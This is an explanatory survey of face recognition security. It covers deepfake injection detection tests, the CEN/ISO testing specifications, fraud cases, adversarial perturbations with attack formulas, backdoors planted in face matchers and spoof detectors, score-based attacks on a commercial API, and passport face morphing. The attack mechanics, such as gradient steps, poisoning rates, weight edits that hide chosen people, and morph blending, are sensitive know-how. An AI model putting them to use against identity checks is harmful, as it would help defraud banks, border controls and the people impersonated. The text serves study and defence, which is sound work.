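In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested how much movement helps detect face swaps. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, of which 36 were genuine and 72 used a live face swap fed through a virtual camera. Half of the attacks used DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion, and together they impersonated 24 identities. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions. UCF, a forensic detector not trained on either program's output, scored the frames.

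The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separated attacks from genuine sessions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and averaged 0.988 across the actions. The next table breaks the result down by type of action.

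| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two demands at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single type of action reached 0.988, so much of the improvement may come from averaging several stretches of video instead of using a single two-second stretch. The experiment had no equally long stretch of holding still for comparison. Most differences between the rows are also within the uncertainty of a test with six people.

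Covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect, and this was the only difference whose 95% interval excluded zero. The researchers had turned on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands visible in front of the swapped face. That may explain the result, but they didn't run the program with the feature off, so they can't be sure. The result could also be chance, since the table has eight comparisons. Still, a service that chose hand-over-face challenges because they exposed older fakes has reason to test them again.

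Attackers also took longer to satisfy a challenge, with a median time of 4.0 seconds using DeepFaceLive and 3.6 using FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 in genuine sessions. *When AI Meets Wall Street* recommends strict time limits, but delay alone gave an AUC of only 0.732 per session, so a limit short enough to stop most attackers would also stop many genuine users. Part of the delay came from generating and transmitting the fake video, and a faster computer might shorten that part.

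Firc and colleagues also built a complete detector that combined these signals and required every action to be finished in time. It missed 2 of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). They discarded timed-out sessions without counting them, so these rates cover only people and attackers who finished. They did not report whether the swapped faces would have matched the targets' identity documents, and all six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group. The results show that the detector could distinguish these fakes from these volunteers, but not how often an attacker would succeed in opening an account.

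### What the standards require of a tester

Europe has a provisional specification for testing defences against injection attacks. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) in October 2024. It is initially valid for three years, and CEN is due to ask its members in late 2026 whether to make it a full European Standard.

The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, builds on CEN's work and is not finished. Comments on the first draft closed in June 2025, and a year later the standard's status page still listed a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. iBeta, a test laboratory, began offering tests against the European specification in June 2026.

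Carta describes three levels in CEN's specification: basic, substantial and high. The numbers below come from ISO/IEC's April 2025 draft and may change before publication.

| Level | Kinds of fake image or video | Injection methods | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | Developer's self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
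| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

At the upper two levels, the tester first agrees on a document that describes the product, the threats and the defences, but must also try attacks that the document doesn't list. An attack counts as discovered if it works once and as exploitable if it works again. The tester adds up points for the attack's difficulty, including the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it required, and whether a human operator was watching.

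An expert might need five days to develop an attack with ordinary equipment and public information, while a less skilled person could repeat it in an afternoon. Developing it scores 3 points for time and 5 for expertise, and repeating it adds 3 for time and 2 for expertise. The total of 13 falls in the "basic" band (10 to 19), so a product fooled by this attack would fail at both upper levels. An attack with 40 points or more counts as "high". A product tested at the substantial level can still pass if such an attack fools it, and the tester records the attack as a residual risk.

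The tester must also make at least 300 legitimate attempts, and the draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. The draft has no equivalent of APCER for attacks, because the tester looks for any repeatable attack rather than measuring the share of attempts that succeed. A pass therefore means that a skilled team with limited time found no sufficiently easy attack. It may not show much about how well the product recognises deepfakes, since a tester who can't get any injection method to work in the allotted time doesn't have to make the fake videos. The draft also leaves the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, such as secure chips, to other standards.

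Vendors already advertise their test results. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* claims that the company's product passed CEN's high level, blocked every injection in 40 days of independent testing and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. This is iProov's own summary rather than the laboratory's report, which the draft lets a developer keep private.

### Fraud cases and claims about numbers

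In 2026, Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia whom they accuse of fooling a company that issues digital certificates, which can serve as signatures. According to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), he appeared in live video calls with forged identity cards while software changed his face to match the photograph on each card. Police count 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 people, but haven't said how many succeeded. The company had already reported a series of suspicious requests, and during one call the false face briefly failed and showed his own. If the police account is right, this was injection, because the company received altered video in place of the camera's picture. The article doesn't identify the software or explain how it fed the altered video into the call.

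A Dutch case led to a conviction, but the method is less clear. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports that a court in 2026 sentenced a 34-year-old man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. He submitted selfies that combined his own face with the one on the identity document, and also altered the photographs on documents. Some of the documents came from people who answered his false advertisement for a flat. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), the fraud was discovered because one application paired a woman's document with a selfie of a man.

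Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reports that prosecutors described the fraud as injecting false biometric data and said the defendant had used fake videos. The reported judgment establishes that he manipulated the images, but not how they entered the bank's app. He could have replaced the camera's data, shown the camera a screen, or used an upload function if the app had one.

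Cases like these don't show how common injection is, and the published figures come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Carta cites iProov's figure of a 783% increase in 2024, without giving the number of attacks it started from. Biometric Update promotes a forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, which comes from a market report and buyers' guide it produced with a consultancy. A vendor sees only the attacks its own software flags, so its count can rise because attacks have increased, it has more customers, or its detector has improved.

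## Adversarial patterns and backdoors in the neural network

An attacker who can study a face recognition network can compute a change to their own picture, or a pattern to wear, that makes the network give a wrong result. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation. Unlike a deepfake, which fools a matcher by presenting the target's face, the altered face may still look like the attacker to a person. Someone with access to the network before it goes into use can also plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a chosen person or object activates.

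### Impersonation as an optimisation problem

Suppose an attacker has a picture x of their own face and wants it to match a target whose picture is t. Let f(x) be the embedding of x, and S the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The attacker looks for a set of pixel changes δ that makes the score as high as possible, while keeping each change within a limit ε so that the picture still looks normal:

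$$\max_{\delta}\; S\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(t)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

The attack succeeds if the score reaches the match threshold. For concealment, the attacker replaces the target's picture with r, their own enrolled reference, and makes the score as low as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; S\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(r)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

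Concealing one's identity is usually easier than impersonating a particular stranger, because an embedding can move away from one's own reference in many directions but towards the stranger's in roughly one.

The usual way to find δ is to follow the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value. Each number is the amount by which the score would rise per unit of increase in that value. Developers already calculate gradients to train the network, so an attacker with a copy can use the same software. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, describe a standard method called projected gradient descent. Applied to a similarity score, one step is

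$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(f(x^{(k)}),\,f(t))\big)\Big)$$

∇ is the gradient. The attack uses only its sign, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount α, in whichever direction raises the score. Π then keeps each value within ε of the original. The attacker repeats the step from the new picture, because the gradient changes with the picture. For concealment, the attacker replaces t with r and the plus sign with a minus.

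### Why invisible changes add up

An aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 in all. Suppose that the values run from 0 to 1, that the attacker changes each by 0.01, and that the mean size of the gradient is 0.001 (the last two figures are invented). To first order, meaning that the gradient stays constant over such a small change, the score rises by

$$37{,}632 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.38$$

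The change to each pixel value adds a hundred-thousandth of a point to the similarity score. Together, the changes raise a stranger's score from 0.10 to 0.48, enough to pass a threshold of 0.35. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, each change is two or three levels, which few people would notice.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score. About half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so most cancel and the typical net effect is about 0.002. A network can therefore work with images from a grainy camera and still fail on a computed pattern no stronger than the grain.

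### Full knowledge, limited knowledge and transfer

To calculate the exact gradient, an attacker needs a copy of the network, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Kilany and Mahfouz call this a white-box attack and note that developers don't usually release their weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy. They can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target, or they can send pictures to the target system and learn from the scores it returns. In an intermediate case, the attacker needs a copy only while training a program that makes perturbations.

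Attacks can transfer between networks because good recognition networks arrange faces in similar ways. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that two faces with similar embeddings in one network tend to have similar embeddings in another. A change that moves a picture towards the target in the substitute network therefore often does so in the real system too, though the agreement is only approximate. When the researchers tested an earlier attack that reconstructs a target's face, the reconstructions had a mean similarity to the target of 0.46 if the attacker knew the network and 0.33 if the attacker had to use a substitute.

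*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) shows that the choice of substitute matters a great deal. The attack targeted anonymising software, which alters the face in a picture so that nobody can recognise the person. The attacker changed the picture beforehand so that the original identity would survive anonymisation. The software relied on an ArcFace network that the researchers had already tuned on adversarial pictures as a defence. The table gives the share of pictures in which ArcFace still recognised the original person.

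| Network that supplied the gradient | Recognised at FMR 0.1% | Recognised at FMR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| ElasticFace | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| CosFace | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| AdaFace | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| MagFace | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| FaceNet | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| No attack | 0% | 0% |

The attack was about three times as successful when the attacker knew the right type of network as when they used the best substitute, and FaceNet was almost useless as a substitute. A high transfer rate between one pair of networks is therefore weak evidence about another pair. Stricter thresholds also helped the defender. CosFace recognised the original person in 26.6% of the pictures made with ArcFace's gradient at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and in 5.2% at 1 in 100,000.

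### What printing, pose and lighting do

A change of 0.01 per pixel value can survive in an image file, but a printer can't reproduce it reliably, and a camera adds blur and noise. A worn pattern also has to stay in the right place. When the wearer turns their head, the pattern shifts and narrows, and alignment then redraws the whole face on a new grid of pixels. A change in lighting can alter every pixel value.

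Physical attackers therefore use strong, visible patterns on a small area. In the invented example, changing a tenth of the pixel values by 0.1 would raise the score by the same 0.38. Attackers can also test patterns across many simulated angles, sizes and lighting conditions and choose the one that works best on average. This pattern is weaker in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone.

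In the best-known early example, from 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed a computed pattern on a pair of glasses so that the wearer would match a chosen target. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes this as a white-box attack that used gradients in the usual way but confined the changes to the glasses.

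Impersonation with a patch is still unreliable. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports that wearers of a computed patch passed as the target in 27% of attempts on FaceNet, compared with 9.1% for adversarial glasses and 4.7% for an adversarial hat. The patch raised the average similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48, but the similarity to the wearer's own pictures fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. A gallery search would therefore tend to rank the wearer above the target if both were enrolled. The patch succeeded in 54% of attempts on a second network, ResNet50, but this is less impressive because random strangers already had an average similarity of 0.68 there without any patch.

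Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey forehead pattern meant to conceal the wearer's identity. They built it without gradients, using roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to add random blobs and keep those that most reduced ArcFace's similarity score. Ten people wore it in one-minute videos while walking towards a camera and turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. With the wearers' reference pictures in the database, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which the researchers hadn't used to design the pattern, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

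The attack worked better on FaceNet than on ArcFace, the network it was designed for, and digital tests suggest a reason. When the researchers pasted another person's forehead over the same area, with no optimisation, similarity fell below the match threshold in 68% of cases on FaceNet but only 6% on ArcFace. FaceNet seems to cope badly with anything unusual on the forehead, so much of the attack's apparent transfer may come from covering part of the face. The researchers report no physical test with a blank patch, which would have separated the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the forehead. The ArcFace result is better evidence that the pattern itself matters, since a plain grey rectangle fooled ArcFace in only 2% of digital tests and the computed pattern did so in 81%. Position mattered too, and trimming one edge of the pattern removed nearly all of its effect.

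Attacks on image files work better because the changes don't have to survive printing. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) uses an image generator to alter the parts of a face that matter most to recognition networks, guided by the gradient of the similarity to the target. In black-box tests, the altered faces passed as the target in an average of 85.9% of cases across four research networks, about 16 percentage points more than with a rival method that adds noise. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 4% of the full brightness range, four times that in the invented example, but the generator makes the change look like natural variation in a face.

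### A master key planted during training

A person who controls a network's training can plant a backdoor in it. Guo and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, and added false examples to the training data. Each one paired a photograph of one of the researchers with a picture of somebody else and was labeled "same person". The trained network accepted that researcher as a match for almost anyone, including people enrolled after training.

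When 1% of the training pairs were false, the researchers' faces passed as a given enrolled person in 56% to 79% of single attempts on the main test set. With 3% false pairs, the range rose to 85% to 98%, and allowing three attempts with different photographs raised the success rate to about 99%. Without the backdoor, single attempts succeeded less than 2% of the time. The weakest result at 3% came from a photograph taken from the side, probably because most of the photographs used to plant the backdoor were taken from the front. Normal accuracy was 94.5% before the attack and 93.2% to 94.4% after it with 3% false pairs, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

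The attack assumes that the attacker fully controls training, as a cloud company might if it trains networks for customers. The training set had more than 20 million pairs, so the "1%" means the attacker added over 200,000 false pairs, although they needed only ten photographs of the person with the master key.

The network's design also helped the attack, because its last layers learned how to compare two faces and the researchers planted the backdoor there. Many current systems have no such layers and compare embeddings by cosine similarity. In those systems a single embedding can't be close to thousands of others that are far apart from each other, so the same attack would not carry over directly.

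### Editing the weights to affect chosen people

In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir planted backdoors in FaceNet, an already trained network, without training it further. Their attacker can read the network's weights, can edit its last layer and has some photographs of the people chosen for the backdoor, but needs no training data and doesn't have to know who is in the gallery. An attacker could plausibly download a free public model, edit it and upload it again as an improved version. Buyers expect a retuned model to have different weights in its last layer, so the edit looks normal.

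To hide a person, the attacker finds the average direction of that person's embeddings and deletes it. If embeddings had three numbers, two photographs of the person might give (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their average direction lies along the first number, and deleting that number leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. Another person's photographs, at (0, 10, 1) and (1, 10, 0), have a similarity of 0.99 before the edit and 0.995 after. The edit removes what the hidden person's photographs have in common and leaves their random differences, but it removes almost nothing that identifies other people.

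The attacker can similarly make two people match by deleting the direction that separates their average embeddings. If those embeddings are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the edit moves both to (½, ½, 0).

When the researchers hid each of ten celebrities separately, the network failed to match two photographs of the hidden celebrity in 97.0% to 98.3% of cases. When they merged the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, photographs of the two matched 98.5% of the time. In these tests, accuracy on everyone else, originally 99.35%, fell by at most about 0.1 percentage points. With all ten celebrities hidden in one network, it was still 98.87%.

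Merging is more sensitive to the threshold than hiding is. For random pairs of people, merging succeeded 94.8% of the time at a threshold set on an ordinary test set, but only 77.5% of the time at a stricter threshold set on pairs of strangers who look alike. A buyer can also check whether the last layer has lost a dimension, which is a trace of the deletion. However, a second version of the edit restores the missing dimension without restoring the information about the chosen people.

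### Poisoning the attack detector

The software that detects photos and screens shown in place of a live face is also a trained network, so an attacker can try to corrupt its training. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) chose one picture of a face replayed on a screen as the trigger. They embedded its facial features in training pictures of live people, with changes a person would hardly notice, and kept the label "live". They aimed to make the trained detector accept the chosen replay while still catching other attacks.

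The next table shows three results from two public datasets. The average error is the mean of the APCER and BPCER.

| Detector and test | Live training pictures replaced | Average error before | Average error after | Chosen attack accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, trained on prints, tested on screens | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet, new poses and expressions | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
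| PatchNet, new cameras | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

Iwamatsu and colleagues call this a realistic threat, but an attacker who can replace at least half of the genuine pictures practically controls the dataset. They also describe the error in the first test as almost unchanged, although it rose by half, and a developer who compared the detector with an earlier version would probably notice. The second test is the most worrying because the chosen attack always passed while the average error went down. Good overall error rates therefore can't rule out a backdoor, though the test doesn't show that an outsider could plant one with a few bad pictures.

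### Adversarial training and purification

In adversarial training, developers attack their own network while they train it. In each round, they compute perturbed versions of the training pictures and teach the network to assign them to the right person. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, this protects against the kinds of attack used in training but leaves the network vulnerable to others. Adversarial training is also slow. If each perturbed picture takes ten gradient steps, a round needs roughly eleven passes through the network instead of one.

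The anonymising software's ArcFace network had received such training, but attackers who used ArcFace's gradient still recovered the original person in about a fifth of pictures.

Purification cleans the picture before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself, for instance by smoothing the picture or redrawing it with an image generator. It must remove the perturbation but keep the details that identify the person. Some systems therefore clean only the pictures that a separate detector flags as adversarial. This avoids degrading genuine users' pictures, but any attack the detector misses reaches the network unchanged.

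Attackers can also design attacks to withstand the removal of adversarial noise. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier attack that could weaken image generators' ability to purify images. Faces like those in *Adv-TGD* are also hard to clean because the attack changes broad features of the face, while smoothing mostly removes fine detail. If the attacker generates an entire face, there may be no added noise to remove.

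### Searching for a hidden trigger

Many backdoors are triggered by an object, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, that makes the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for finding such objects without a picture of the trigger. For each identity the network can recognise, the method computes a pattern that pushes the network towards identifying many different faces as that person. It then searches a collection of hats, glasses, masks and other accessories for the one that most resembles the pattern, and tests that object on ordinary faces.

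On 50 networks with one trigger each, the method's top five suggestions included the right type and colour of object 74% of the time. Trying every object in many positions had a 56% success rate. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the method's rate fell to 20%, though the objects it suggested often activated the backdoor anyway.

Deciding whether a network has a backdoor was harder. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, one setting detected 94% of the backdoors but also flagged half of the clean networks. (Ten networks can't give a rate of 94%, so the paper must have counted in some other way.) The researchers suggest that some of these false alarms were accidental weaknesses, meaning objects that confused a network although nobody had planted them. That may be true, but buyers won't keep using a test that makes them reject half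 of all clean products. The method also needs a fixed list of identities to check, which most current systems don't have, since they produce embeddings for people they have never seen.

Wahida and colleagues check the pictures instead of the network. They use five general-purpose models that interpret both images and text to check each face for signs of a trigger, such as a sticker or unusual make-up, and flag the picture by majority vote. Software then corrects flagged pictures using gradient steps like those of an attack, but aimed at stopping the network from recognising the wrong person. The researchers report that this method detected and corrected every poisoned picture in their tests on three datasets, with no loss of accuracy on clean ones.

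A perfect score on triggers that the researchers selected is weak evidence about triggers they didn't think of. Without special training, similar models did badly at the related task of spotting printed photos and screens. Neither defence would find the weights that Zehavi and colleagues edited, which respond to a person's ordinary face and need no object.

### Do the attacks assume too much access?

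A common objection to these attacks is that they require unrealistic access, and Zehavi and colleagues raise it against attacks on the input. They argue that an attacker often can't edit the picture inside a secure system, may not know the reference photo, and would look strange wearing a computed pattern at a border, where an officer can ask people to remove their glasses. This is a good argument about staffed border gates, but it is weaker for online services, where the user supplies the picture.

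The best evidence against the objection comes from tests on Amazon's face comparison service, whose network the researchers could not inspect. The service returns a confidence score out of 100. The default threshold is 80, but Amazon recommends 99 for police use. In 2025, Kim and colleagues generated complete synthetic faces meant to match a target while appearing to be of the opposite sex. *Breaking High Confidence*, by a related team, then dropped the requirement about sex and developed the attack to pass the 99 threshold.

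| Attack | Target photographs | Matched at 80 | Matched at 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no scores from Amazon | LFW | 24–48% | 2–7% |
| 2025, no scores from Amazon | FairFace | 0–0.01% | 0% |
| 2025, 100 scores per target | LFW | 86–91% | 5–6% |
| 2025, 100 scores per target | FairFace | 91–94% | 12–14% |
| 2026, 100 scores per target | LFW | at least 93% | 93% |

Transfer alone was unreliable and failed almost completely on FairFace. Scores made the difference, because each one shows how close the target is to a face the attacker already knows. A hundred such scores roughly locate the target's embedding, much as distances to known landmarks locate a point on a map, and the attacker then generates a face with an embedding near that position. If embeddings have d numbers and pointed in random directions, k scores would recover a direction with a typical cosine similarity to the target of

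$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

For 100 scores and 512 numbers, this is 0.44. Many research systems use a threshold of at most about 0.34, so 100 scores are enough in principle. Real faces don't fill all 512 dimensions evenly, and the 2026 attack gains more from the same number of scores by choosing comparison faces that cover the main ways people differ.

The number 100 does not include the service's scores for the 4,950 pairs of comparison faces, which both attacks also use. The attacker has to collect these scores only once, but without them the 2025 attack almost never succeeded at the 99 threshold. Query limits would slow the attacks but not prevent them. Kaznacheev and colleagues give Microsoft's limits as 20 requests a minute for free users and 10 a second by default for paying ones, so 10,000 queries would take a free user about eight hours and a paying user about 17 minutes.

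The attack still requires access to scores, and a bank's customer normally sees only whether the check passed. The Amazon tests sent image files straight to the matcher, with no camera or attack detector. To use a generated face in a selfie check, an attacker would also have to show it on a screen or inject it, and neither paper measures how often that would work.

The 2025 researchers found a way around both obstacles on dating apps. They used Amazon's service to make synthetic faces that matched their own, posted these as profile pictures, and took the apps' live face checks themselves. The accounts received verification badges on three apps, though the attack only partly worked on one. Two of the apps are publicly known to use Amazon's technology, so the researchers could get the scores directly from Amazon. A presentation attack detector had nothing to find, because the face in front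 of the camera was real and only the app's reference picture was fake.

A service can defend against the attack by returning only "match" or "no match", or by adding noise to its scores. Kim and colleagues worry that hiding scores may conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions, although a company could presumably explain a refusal without giving an exact score. They also trained a trial network from the start for a stricter threshold, which cut the attack's success by more than 80% compared with two existing networks. Raising the threshold on a network that wasn't trained for it turns away more genuine users and, as the 2026 result at 99 shows, may not stop the attack.

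This work includes no comparable test of backdoors on a commercial product. The researchers trained, poisoned or edited all the networks themselves. Whether an attacker could do the same depends on where a company gets its network and training data, and on whether anyone can change them before the company receives them.

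## Morphed photographs that match two people

A morph is a single image blended to match two or more people. An attacker using a mask or a fake video has to fool the system on every visit, but an attacker using a morph only has to get it past the official who enrols it. After that, the stored reference is wrong, so a border gate can work as designed and still admit the wrong person.

### How two people come to share a passport

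Grother, Ngan and Watson describe the attack in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, using the US passport application as it stood in 2024. An accomplice applies for a passport in his own name and mails in a two-inch print that blends his face with the face of the person who wants to travel. An official scans the print and approves it because it looks like the applicant. At the border, the second person presents the passport, and the photograph is similar enough to their face that the officer or gate lets them through.

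Ngan and Grother (2025) call a passport issued with a morphed photograph a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document in their guide for agencies, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (NIST IR 8584). The government did issue the passport, so an inspection for forged paper or an altered chip finds nothing wrong.

In 2018 a member of a German activist group obtained a passport with a morphed photograph that included the face of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Criminals have used the method too. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* describes passengers on one flight who passed through automatic gates with morphed passports before a Polish border guard caught one of them. They had paid between €15,000 and €30,000 for the passports and wanted refugee status in Canada. Slovenia detected more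 than 40 cases between 2020 and late 2022, and a researcher put the number reported across the EU at over 1,000 in 2020. The number of undetected cases is unknown. According to Ngan and Grother, the known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration work, not through morph detection software.

### What each kind of morph blends

A landmark morph blends pixels. Software finds the same points in both portraits, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and moves each point to a position between the two originals. It then divides the faces into triangles, stretches each triangle to fit its new corners, and averages the colours. If α is the second person's share of the blend, each point p and each colour value I in the morph is

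$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_1 + \alpha\,p_2 \qquad\quad I = (1-\alpha)\,I_1 + \alpha\,I_2$$

where the colours come from the stretched pictures. Details between the landmarks don't line up perfectly, so the average can leave double edges or smudges around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows. An attacker can retouch these by hand, or print the picture and scan it again to hide them.

An attacker can make a morph with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which includes a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. The attacker finds the list that reproduces each portrait, averages the two lists, and generates a face from the result. Because the software draws one new face, the morph has no double edges, although it may have other flaws. MIPGAN, a method from 2021, also adjusts the averaged list so that the finished face stays similar to both people.

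Diffusion morphs also blend codes, but the picture is drawn by a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. The *DiM* project encodes each portrait in two forms, one that guides the drawing and one that serves as its noisy starting point. It blends the two portraits in each form, and the model draws a face from the results. At a 2026 workshop of the European Association for Biometrics, Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology called diffusion morphs the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

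The choice of people to blend matters as much as the software. A blend of a man and a woman will usually look wrong to an alert official when either of them presents it, but two people of the same sex and race and of similar age can each plausibly claim that the photograph is of them.

### Why the midpoint matches both faces

An idealised model explains why morphs work. Suppose that two strangers have embeddings at right angles, so that their cosine similarity is 0, and that blending their portraits puts the morph's embedding exactly halfway between them. With two numbers instead of 512, the strangers could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the morph (½, ½). The morph's arrow has length 0.71, and its similarity to either person is

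$$S = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times 0.71} \approx 0.71$$

If the embeddings of n people are all at right angles to one another, a morphed photograph can have a similarity of up to 1/√n to each person. For two people, that is about 0.71, far above a threshold of 0.35. Four people would each score 0.5, and even eight people could share one photograph at that threshold.

*Face Morphing with Diffusion Models* describes the same weakness in terms of acceptance regions. Each enrolled person has a region of embeddings that the system accepts as that person. A low threshold makes these regions wide enough to overlap, and the embedding of a successful morph falls in the overlap.

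Real morphs score lower than the model predicts, partly because the gate compares the morph with a new picture of the traveller, not with the portrait used in the blend. If the two pictures of the traveller have a similarity of 0.7, the expected score against the morph falls to about 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.5. With four people in the blend it falls to 0.35, right at the threshold, which helps explain why two-person morphs are the main concern. Attackers also blend pictures or generator codes, not embeddings, and the midpoint of two codes doesn't necessarily produce a face whose embedding is halfway between those of the original faces. Methods such as MIPGAN try to correct for this.

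An accomplice may want the photograph to look mostly like him, because the passport official will compare it with his other documents. But this makes the second traveller less likely to match. With a 70:30 blend, the accomplice's similarity score is 0.92 and the second traveller's is 0.39. The second score is above the 0.35 threshold, but it drops to 0.28 after the same reduction for a new picture, so the gate stays shut.

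Similar faces make the attack easier. If the two people's embeddings already have a similarity c, an even blend scores

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

with each of them. For c = 0.2 this is 0.77 instead of 0.71.

### MMPMR and the most accurate matchers

Testers measure a matcher's vulnerability with the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match everyone blended into them. For two people with similarity scores S₁ and S₂ and a threshold T,

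$$\text{MMPMR}(T) = \frac{\text{morphs whose lower score, } \min(S_1,S_2), \text{ is at least } T}{\text{all morphs}}$$

If 90 of 100 morphs match the first person and 80 match the second, but only 75 match both, the MMPMR is 75%. This rate depends on the matcher's threshold, which should be reported with it. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing public test, sets each matcher's threshold to give an FMR of 0.01%. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) reports MMPMR at FMRs of 1% and 0.1%. Those thresholds are much looser, so more morphs would pass even with the same matcher.

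The best matchers remain highly vulnerable to morphs. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports on a talk that Mei Ngan of NIST gave in May 2026 about algorithms from five leading developers. Over seven years, the algorithms' miss rates on ordinary photographs had fallen sharply, but they had become only slightly less vulnerable to morphs, if at all. In 2022, Ngan had reported that the more accurate algorithms tended to be especially vulnerable.

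The idealised model suggests why. If strangers' embeddings pointed in random directions in 512 dimensions, a threshold of about 0.16 would hold the FMR to 1 in 10,000. Real faces are less evenly spread and need a higher threshold, but a better matcher still lowers strangers' scores and raises those of genuine pairs. This opens a gap between the two groups, where a morph's score falls. A threshold above 0.71 would reject the model's morphs, but also travellers who no longer look much like their passport photographs.

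Ngan also said that if developers concentrate on telling twins apart, "the morphing problem may naturally go away". A person usually looks more like their identical twin than like a blend of themselves and a stranger, so a matcher that rejected twins while accepting ten-year-old photographs of the right person should also reject most morphs. Current matchers are far from doing this. In 2025, NIST showed that two leading algorithms falsely matched siblings at scores reached by fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of different people.

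Morphs with a high MMPMR on one matcher may not pass on others. ISO/IEC 20059, a 2025 international standard for testing resistance to morphs, therefore describes a second measure, the morphing attack potential. This is a table of how many morphs match on a given number of live attempts and a given number of different systems. A morph that matches many pictures of both people on every system tested is more dangerous than one that matched once on one system.

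### Single-image detection, differential detection and demorphing

Single-image detection, one of the two main forms of morphing attack detection (MAD), checks the suspect photograph alone for traces left by blending or by an image generator. A passport office has only that photograph when someone first applies.

Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *SRL-MAD*, built a detector of this kind that is trained without morphs. It splits a picture into patterns from coarse to fine. In natural pictures, the strength of these patterns declines in a regular way as they get finer, so the detector subtracts the expected decline and examines what is left. A small network reduces the remainder to one number, and the detector classifies the picture as a morph if that number is unusual for a genuine face. Training without morphs keeps the detector from learning the marks of one particular morphing program,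 but it may also flag pictures that are unusual for other reasons.

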